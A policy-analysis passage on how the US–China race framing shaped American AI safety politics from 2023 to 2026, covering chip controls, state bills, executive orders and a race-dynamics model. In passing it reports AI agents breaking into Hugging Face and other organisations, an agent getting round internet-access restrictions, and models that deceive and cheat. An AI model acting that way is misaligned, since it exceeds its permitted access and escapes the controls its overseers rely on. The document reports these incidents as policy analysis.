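While Congress argued about safety rules, Jacobin attacked the October 2022 chip controls, which Cruz had ignored. Jacob Davis wrote articles for the magazine in 2023 and 2024 that blamed CSET for the controls. In the second, he complained that most critics of effective altruism looked only at its effects inside the United States, such as biased algorithms. He thought the movement's worst effect was the "escalation of economic hostility toward China".

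After DeepSeek's success, Davis (2025) extended the argument in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, writing that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods and so had strengthened the rival they were meant to hold back. He also listed CSET alumni who still worked at the Commerce Department or at federally backed institutions a month after President Trump took office. He pointed out that investors in Nvidia had lost money as soon as DeepSeek appeared, but the advisers who had made the same bet on computing power had kept their jobs.

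Davis is right that nobody votes for such advisers and that they seldom face consequences for mistakes. But one month was too early to say that they had survived the change of government, and DeepSeek's chief executive still named chip bans as his company's main problem. Davis also acknowledged that CSET's Jack Corrigan had been urging Washington since 2021 to put more weight on talent, and in December 2024 had warned against relying on computing power alone. Davis dismissed Corrigan's role after DeepSeek as the centre's way of hedging. But Corrigan had held this view for more than three years, so his role is better evidence that CSET's staff disagreed with one another.

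### Whether the critics spared the China policy

Until the end of 2024, the members of Congress who attacked the network asked about the executive order, NIST's grants and British influence, not about its China work.

Nvidia changed this in 2025. It hoped to sell China as much as $50 billion of AI chips over the following year, and Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act threatened those sales. According to the New York Times report *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*, the company's lobbyists presented this Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia from "A.I. doomers". Banks called it an "America First amendment". A Washington Examiner article on Horizon and Banks repeated Stretton's 2023 remark that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. By then the remark did not fit well, because the industry's largest company was fighting the bill.

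Anger at effective altruists probably had little to do with the bill's failure or with Trump's approval of H200 sales, since Nvidia wanted the revenue and David Sacks already favoured selling chips to China. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the administration's stated policy was still to deny China the best chips but that it had fallen short in practice.

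Chip controls also kept strong Republican support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export control bills in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), and a bill to stop chip smuggling was moving forward. Republicans could defend chip controls as a measure against China even after Nvidia linked the controls to effective altruists, but few were willing to defend licensing on any grounds.

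### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In 2026 the hostility spread from Congress to the administration. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, attacked Anthropic, although it had argued harder than any other AI developer for denying China chips. In a post that *Department of War* reproduces, he demanded unrestricted use of its models for every lawful purpose and accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". That day he said he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. According to CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Trump also announced a government-wide ban on the company's tools, which CFR thought legally dubious.

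Other Republicans suspected foreign interference. In June three House members asked for a briefing on foreign campaigns to slow American AI (The Washington Times, 2026). The following month Representative Lance Gooden of Texas asked the Justice Department to investigate whether nonprofits with foreign links were shaping the debate in ways that suited Beijing (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe Into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*). Cruz had earlier suspected European governments of influencing AI policy. Gooden's letter relied on a Bitcoin Policy Institute report on Chinese and Russian state media that opposed American data centres (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, 2026). His announcement did not name effective altruists.

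In September, days after Amodei asked AI laboratories to pace frontier development, effective altruism became a target of the administration's top voices, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reported that Trump had called the danger from AI a hoax and said that a conspiracy against data centres helped only China. Official Pentagon accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to its concern for animals, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, 2026). David Sacks called the groups that wanted stricter rules a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Critics cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to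 Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) saw the campaign as a distraction from growing public worry about AI.

Conservative journalists again examined the network's funding. Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warned about AI. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most ambitious claim in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. The article investigated an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of AI laboratories asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits had helped to organise the letter, and the article linked their leaders and funders to effective altruism through old jobs, donations and, in one case, an EA Forum account opened in 2015.

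These links show that the people involved knew one another and shared some funders. The writers found no message or plan to support their claim of a "premeditated effort", and the signatories had a more obvious reason to write, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers that month. In 2023 Lieu had been unsure whether AI posed a threat on that scale, but on 23 July 2026 he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in in his press release. The newspaper notes that he had taken donations from Anthropic, but the break-in explains the timing better.

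### How both charges could circulate at once

In 2025 James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, wrote that effective altruists wanted China to win the AI race. Jacobin had earlier accused them of stirring up conflict with China. Both Erwin and the magazine could point to real policies, because the same donors had supported people who wanted limits on Chinese companies and people who wanted limits on American ones. Erwin attacked licensing and bureaucratic oversight but did not mention export controls. He also claimed that a fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come up with the senator's licensing plan, but nobody has shown this to be true.

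The two charges contradict each other only if they are read as claims about what effective altruists want. Chip controls might worsen relations with Beijing and safety rules might slow American laboratories, so someone could reasonably oppose both. Erwin's claim about motive is much weaker, since he supported it mainly by citing the movement's belief that helping all of humanity matters more than helping one's own family and neighbours. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* makes a similar complaint and says that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. But a person who cares equally about everyone may still fear the Chinese Communist Party, and many effective altruists in AI policy do.

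The race framing also makes such accusations easy, because under it any delay to an American company counts as help for China. Supporters and opponents can even describe the same policy in conflicting terms. Banks said his chip bill would keep American technology from an enemy, while Nvidia said it came from people who were afraid of AI.

### The cost to safety measures

The attacks probably did less to defeat safety rules than their timing suggests. Trump revoked Biden's executive order four months after Cruz's letter to RAND, but he was likely to do so anyway. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could revoke the order and had advised Congress to pass something more permanent. Cruz quoted this against them. Licensing had powerful opponents in the industry, and by 2025 Altman himself was asking for lighter rules. Obernolte, who had signed the House letter to NIST,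 introduced a version of the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, on the same day that Lieu introduced his bill.

The damage to advocates' reputations is easier to see. AFP reports that Amodei now distances himself from effective altruism, though he was a key figure in its early days. This is unlikely to reassure critics who suspect a hidden network. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and he wants to use the attention to explain them better. The movement has no leader who can speak for it. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, a charity platform, thinks this is good but concedes that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

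The funding complaint may also affect who gets to test AI models. Some bills before Congress would have the government license independent organisations to do this. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) reports that people involved in the drafting described several possible conditions, not all of which would apply to any one group. Testers might have to be for-profit companies, wait before hiring former laboratory staff, or refuse money from funders with ties to the laboratories. There are sound reasons to keep testers independent of the companies whose models they judge, but the paper argues that the conditions could exclude METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and that admitting only for-profit companies would do nothing to prevent conflicts of interest.

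## How Washington used the race framing after 2023

After 2023, people on both sides of the main American arguments about AI rules cited China. It is easiest to judge whether this made policy more or less cautious by looking at each decision separately and asking who mentioned China, what happened to the safeguard in question, and whether something else explains the result.

### California's two safety bills

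Andreessen Horowitz's website against SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety-testing bill, gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The start-up investor Y Combinator also lobbied against the bill. Opponents claimed that the bill would help China, and Fortune (2024) reported that they also called it vague, feared that developers would be liable for what customers did with their models, and expected it to hurt start-ups and open-source developers.

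OpenAI used competition with China to argue that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate AI. In an August letter to the state senator Scott Wiener about his AI bill, OpenAI (2024) said that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage "against countries like China". The company praised President Biden's executive order on AI and backed a bill to support the US AI Safety Institute. Five months later President Trump repealed the order, and anyone the letter had persuaded to wait for federal rules had neither those nor the state bill. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws.

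California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said this left developers of extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress who had opposed the bill, also gave reasons other than China. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she asked for rules based on empirical data and said the issue belonged at the federal level. Newsom did worry about harming innovation, and politicians do not always give all their reasons, but the veto is weaker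 evidence against the race framing than critics of that framing suggest.

OpenAI was blunter the following year, while California was considering a milder bill, SB 53. Lehane (2025) told Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from rules that burdened their American competitors. He asked the governor to imagine the space race if such rules had held back California's aerospace industry. He wanted the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The China argument may have helped make SB 53 weaker than SB 1047, but Newsom's objections to the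 earlier bill would also explain the difference.

### The repeal of Biden's order

Biden's October 2023 order used a law meant for national defence to impose a reporting duty on developers of the most powerful models. Security language may have helped win this safeguard, but China's part is hard to isolate. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". But the duty applied to American companies whatever China did, and the officials who wrote it had worries about weapons and cyberattacks that did not depend on a race.

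Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this ended the requirement to report the results of safety tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. A week later, David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

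DeepSeek cannot have caused the repeal of Biden's AI order. Trump was keeping a campaign promise, as Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* points out, and would have revoked the order without R1. Sacks's comparison was also shaky, because China had recently adopted AI rules of its own, according to Fortune (2025). Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a replacement order that said Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership", as quoted in RFID Journal's *DeepSeek Emergence Comes as Trump Focuses on AI*. But when a reporter asked him whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

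Sacks's defence of the repeal probably mattered more for later debate, because it presented the repeal as an answer to DeepSeek. A senator who wanted to bring the reporting duty back then had to explain why it would not help China. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armies.

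### The AI Action Plan and the ban on state laws

In March 2025 companies told the White House what they wanted in its AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited the country in support of every proposal, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the company warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

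The White House opened the plan that July by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It promised to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI rules and buy more AI for the military. These promises overlap with OpenAI's requests, but its submission may have changed little, because the officials in charge already held such views and came from the same circle of investors and companies. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

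The race argument was less successful in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race without it. Congress did not enact the ban, which left states free to regulate AI, as California did that autumn with SB 53. In this small sample, citing China worked better with a president who could act alone than with legislators who needed one another's votes.

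### Leading the Future

Companies then used the argument in elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. (A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) It raised more than $100 million and said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

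Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law similar to SB 53. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the group spent $8 million to defeat him in a Democratic primary in June 2026. He lost, although Public First, a rival group that Anthropic helps fund, spent $15 million to support him. Nobody has shown that voters turned against Bores because of China.

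In the November midterms, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won their races, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison overstates Leading the Future's success because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. Wiener won a House seat with Public First's help. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, so a message about staying ahead of China may have had limited appeal. Leading the Future's spending could still discourage legislators from writing another bill like the RAISE Act, an effect that election results cannot measure.

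### The postponed testing order and CAISI

The race framing worked against caution most clearly on 21 May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. He had invited technology executives to the White House for the signing. "We're leading China," he told reporters. "We're leading everybody, and I don't want to do anything" to get in the way of that.

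*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes the lobbying behind the decision. Sacks, who had left the government in March, phoned Trump to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the order. Trump gave China as his reason, but Musk and Zuckerberg also ran companies that might have to wait for tests.

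After a 12-day postponement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, setting up a voluntary review of models before release. A week later Sacks was still warning that overregulation could cost America its lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Without the drafts, nobody outside the government can tell how much the lobbying weakened the order.

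Most of the pressure for testing came from people who were not talking about China. The White House began considering the order after Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, wrote to ask that the government test and approve powerful models. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted tests before release. The institute had an interest in that result, but Kahn says other polls also found that most Republicans were worried about AI.

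The China argument was more useful in defending the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. After the June order, the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings while the National Security Agency and others developed a classified way to test models' hacking ability. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June. He argued that CAISI had played a leading role in showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones, and had found security flaws in DeepSeek's models that businesses needed to know about (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

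An argument like Budd's can protect a safety body that might otherwise have little Republican support, but it best protects the body's work on Chinese models. A published test of DeepSeek helps American companies choose a supplier and does not require any American developer to fix a model. Budd alone signed the letter, which was mostly about the value of open research.

Trump returned to the race framing when Dario Amodei called for slower development in September. He said he worried about giving up America's edge and that winning would itself help address the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it (*'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

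### Selling chips in order to win

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) observes that in March 2025 no major technology company dared suggest that China should get leading American AI chips. A few months later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to allow H20 sales to China by arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were so offended that they told developers not to buy the chip.

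Officials who favoured chip sales to China kept using the race framing. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," David Sacks said in October 2025 while defending the administration against people who wanted a harder line (Bloomberg, *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance*, 2025). Safety advocates who had justified chip controls as a way to win were badly placed to object, because they had invited officials to judge the controls by whether America won, and Sacks had a different idea of winning. He would have found it harder to reuse the argument that controls limit misuse or make a future treaty easier to verify.

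By 11 May 2026, none of the chips approved for Chinese buyers after the H200 decision of December 2025 had shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had by then approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for these buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. Nvidia says it has halted H200 shipments to China since May.

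Policy swung back toward chip controls in November 2026. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, the former head of a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A few days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Anthropic, other supporters of controls and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had wanted the restriction for months. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent pushed for it against advisers who were sceptical of a trade war with Beijing, and got it only hours before he and Trump left for Asia. The scandal over Huang probably helped with the timing.

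Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, under pressure from Trump. Huang then told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control powers to order Anthropic, an American company, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from five Democratic senators describes what followed (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The government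 had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak.

It is unclear whether the order counts as a safety measure. Few government actions have restrained a released American model so forcefully, and a jailbreak is a safety problem. But the department published no standard that the models had failed, and it negotiated the solution in private. Export law also addresses the danger of foreigners obtaining the technology, so an order against foreign users would do nothing about an American who used the same jailbreak, or about a model that acted against its developer's wishes.

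Competition with China became part of the argument afterwards, when the senators cited it in their letter of 3 August to support clearer rules. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, which were cheap and always available. Their evidence was that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order, and that the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. The share price is weak evidence, since a single stock can double for many reasons. The senators asked the administration to explain its standards and appeals process, and wanted Congress to write a public framework for evaluating frontier models.

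The senators used the China argument to ask for a law on testing, which comes closest to what safety advocates hoped the argument would do. The argument also limits which laws the senators would accept. They wanted a "competitiveness-enhancing" process, and a rule that kept a dangerous model off the market for a year might not qualify, even if it worked as intended.

### What safety rules cost in the race

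Much of the case against safeguards assumes that they slow American laboratories enough to matter. Scott Alexander estimated the effect at Astral Codex Ten. He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, which ask the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for mass-casualty dangers and report what they find. Two nonprofits that run such tests had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million by his estimate, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would be at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would bring the full cost to about 1%. With another 1% for outside audits and chip location checks, a tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

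The formula for the lag between the two countries turns this into time. If a rule raises training costs by a fraction x, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the lead shrinks by

lost lead in years = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

With x = 0.02 and g = 5, the loss is between four and five days. If efficiency also triples each year, so that g = 15, it is under three days. Alexander said he might be wrong by a factor of ten. At x = 0.2, the loss is about six weeks for g = 5 and three and a half weeks for g = 15, which would noticeably shorten a lead of six to nine months but not reverse it. He thought the chip sales then under discussion could cut the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same formula, the loss would then be a full year for g = 5 or seven months for g = 15. He found it strange that Sacks opposed safety rules for the sake of the race but supported the chip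 sales.

Alexander also argued that the direction of the effect is uncertain. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their model weights, and security that keeps a rogue AI from escaping a data centre also makes it harder for a Chinese spy to get in. A cheap rule now might prevent the panicky regulation that would follow a disaster. These points are reasonable, though a company can describe its security measures to a regulator without having good ones.

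Training cost is probably the wrong measure for some rules. A test that held back a model for 90 days, the longest period in the order Trump postponed, would take up time equal to a third to a half of the lead Sacks described. The loss would be smaller than that, because a laboratory can train its next model while it waits and Chinese companies cannot copy answers from an unreleased model. Alexander's figure also covers only what advocates were asking for in 2025. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a release, and in September he asked laboratories to slow down. Slowing down is meant to take time, so nobody can defend it with Alexander's 1% figure. Alexander accepts that stronger rules could one day matter, especially if China solves its chip shortage in the 2030s.

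*Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies instead that any speed gained by dropping rules would not last. It reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. But an opponent of regulation can use the same numbers to argue that the gap is too small for the United States to risk any delay.

### Without the safety advocates

The table sets the main decisions side by side, with the most likely explanation apart from China.

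| Decision | Who cited China, and for what | Result for safeguards | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Investors and OpenAI, against it | Vetoed | Newsom disliked its design |
| Repeal of Biden's order, 2025 | Sacks, in defence of the repeal | Reporting duty lost | Campaign promise |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Its supporters, for it | State laws survived | Not applicable |
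| SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI, against separate state rules | Passed | Not applicable |
| H20 and H200 sales, 2025 | Both sides | Chip limits loosened | Nvidia's lobbying |
| Testing order, 2026 | Trump, for postponing it | Delayed, then signed as voluntary | Rival developers' lobbying |
| CAISI's publications, 2026 | Budd, for continuing them | Unclear | Not applicable |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Senators, for a clear law | Models offline for up to 18 days | Jailbreak |

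The May 2026 case is the only one in which the decision-maker cited China at the time as his reason for rejecting a safeguard. Except possibly for Biden's reporting requirement, none of these cases shows that the China argument led to a binding safety rule for American developers.

Industry would almost certainly have used the race argument without help from safety advocates. Mark Zuckerberg was using it in 2018. Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told him in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran television advertisements about the race and argued against state laws. These people had money and direct access to the president, and Sacks could make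 the argument without the idea of imminent AGI, which advocates had done the most to spread.

The advocates' support may have mattered indirectly. A senator might discount what Andreessen says about regulation because he invests in AI companies, but would find it harder to discount a warning about China from someone who also warns about extinction. In 2025 Amodei conceded that the China argument against American rules holds in a close race. This gave opponents of those rules a safety advocate to cite, though there is no sign that Trump or Sacks did so. The advocates more clearly gave up a simple answer, like the one Stuart Russell gave senators in 2023, that rules are worth having whatever China does.

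The best evidence that safety measures could win support without the race framing is that voluntary testing survived the objection about China in 2026. Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face did more to change minds than any argument about a lead over China. Yet the framing still determines which measures pass most easily. At the start of December, Lau and colleagues reported that the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A revised FRONTIER Act, with more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, had not yet regained the support of its Republican co-author.

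## Whether a lead makes restraint and agreement with China easier

Safety advocates who want the United States ahead of China expect that American laboratories would use some of the lead to be more cautious, and that Beijing would be more willing to negotiate. Anthropic expects both from a lead of 12 to 24 months. A simple mathematical model that predates the race talk in Washington helps show when it is reasonable to expect more caution from the laboratories.

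### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
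- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. Full safety costs one unit of capability, so Δ = 0.5 means that the lead would pay for half of it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That gives it a chance of success of about s − Δ. If it holds back instead, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets s(1 − e). It prefers to hold back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that the leader can afford

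s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster, 1 − s.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The direction of the changes matters more than the percentages, which can't serve as forecasts because nobody can measure enmity or say how many months of work make up one unit of capability. A longer lead always allows at least as much safety (reading down a column), which supports Amodei, but more hostility always reduces safety or leaves it unchanged (reading along a row), which supports his critics.

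A policy can change both the lead and the level of enmity. For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 allow a safety level of 0.5. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3 but the hostility around them raises enmity to 0.6, safety stays at 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.8 instead, the leader's safety level falls to about 0.38 despite the larger lead.

The enmity in the formula is that of the second-place team, which has to decide whether to gamble. If the United States leads, what matters is how much Beijing fears an American victory. American officials who promise lasting dominance are likely to increase that fear, while Amodei's original offer to share AI's benefits would reduce it if Beijing believed him. There is some sign that the lead itself increases Beijing's fear. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that the hacking abilities of American models posed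 "serious risks" to China's critical infrastructure.

The case for a lead faces a further difficulty because the teams in the model can be companies as well as countries. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but roughly the same condition applies to each rival separately. Suppose that a Chinese laboratory is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.8, and an American one is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.4. Competition with the Chinese laboratory alone would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.5, but competition with the American one would allow only 0.25. Doubling the lead over the Chinese laboratory would therefore not change the leader's safety level. More competitors also raise the risk in this version of the model. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

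In later models, a leader's caution achieves less. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes one from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players weigh the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the chance that the prize does not exist. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end this outcome, but it ends if the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The columnist thinks Amodei expects something like Subversion and is trying to prevent it with export controls.

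*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the better AI system gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Even if safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can, both may keep racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh. In that model, a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

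Armstrong and his co-authors found, by contrast, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. Ignorance can make a team more careful in a single race, but two rivals who have agreed to slow down each need to see that the other is doing so. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would make such an agreement harder to keep.

### Whether American companies spent their lead on safety

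Anthropic once promised to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It removed that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

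This company policy applies the lead-as-buffer argument, and it is what the race model predicts of a team with a close rival. It also shows a weakness in the argument, because a promise that depends on a lead lapses when the race is closest, which is when Amodei thinks the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The competitor need not be Chinese, so the promise could also lapse if OpenAI or Google caught up.

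The best example of a company giving up some of its lead for safety came two months later, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Amodei has since claimed that withholding the Mythos models probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months, according to a Reuters report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker is hostile to Amodei, but the claim is his own and nobody has checked it. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, about two months after the partners got Mythos.

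The summer's pauses were instead responses to security incidents involving the companies' own models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

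The companies did not wait for a long lead over China before these pauses. By Epoch AI's measure, the average gap was about seven months, far less than the two years Amodei had hoped for in 2025. He had also said then that only very strong evidence of danger would stop evenly matched rivals. The events of summer 2026 support that view, since the companies stopped after their own systems had done alarming things. A lead may have made stopping easier, but the companies have not cited it as the reason.

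The lab employees who signed July's open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", wanted to go further than these pauses. Amodei adopted the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

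Amodei had always seen little value in earlier proposals for a pause. He wrote that studying the models of 2023 to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four uses he proposed for the extra time: better day-to-day security and monitoring, alignment research, the study of what happens inside models, and better tests.

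His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading laboratory with roughly the access of an employee, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with antitrust exemptions where needed. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote in the essay that global pacing would require China's cooperation, and he proposed four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and he repeated the requests Anthropic made in May on chips and distillation. Democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

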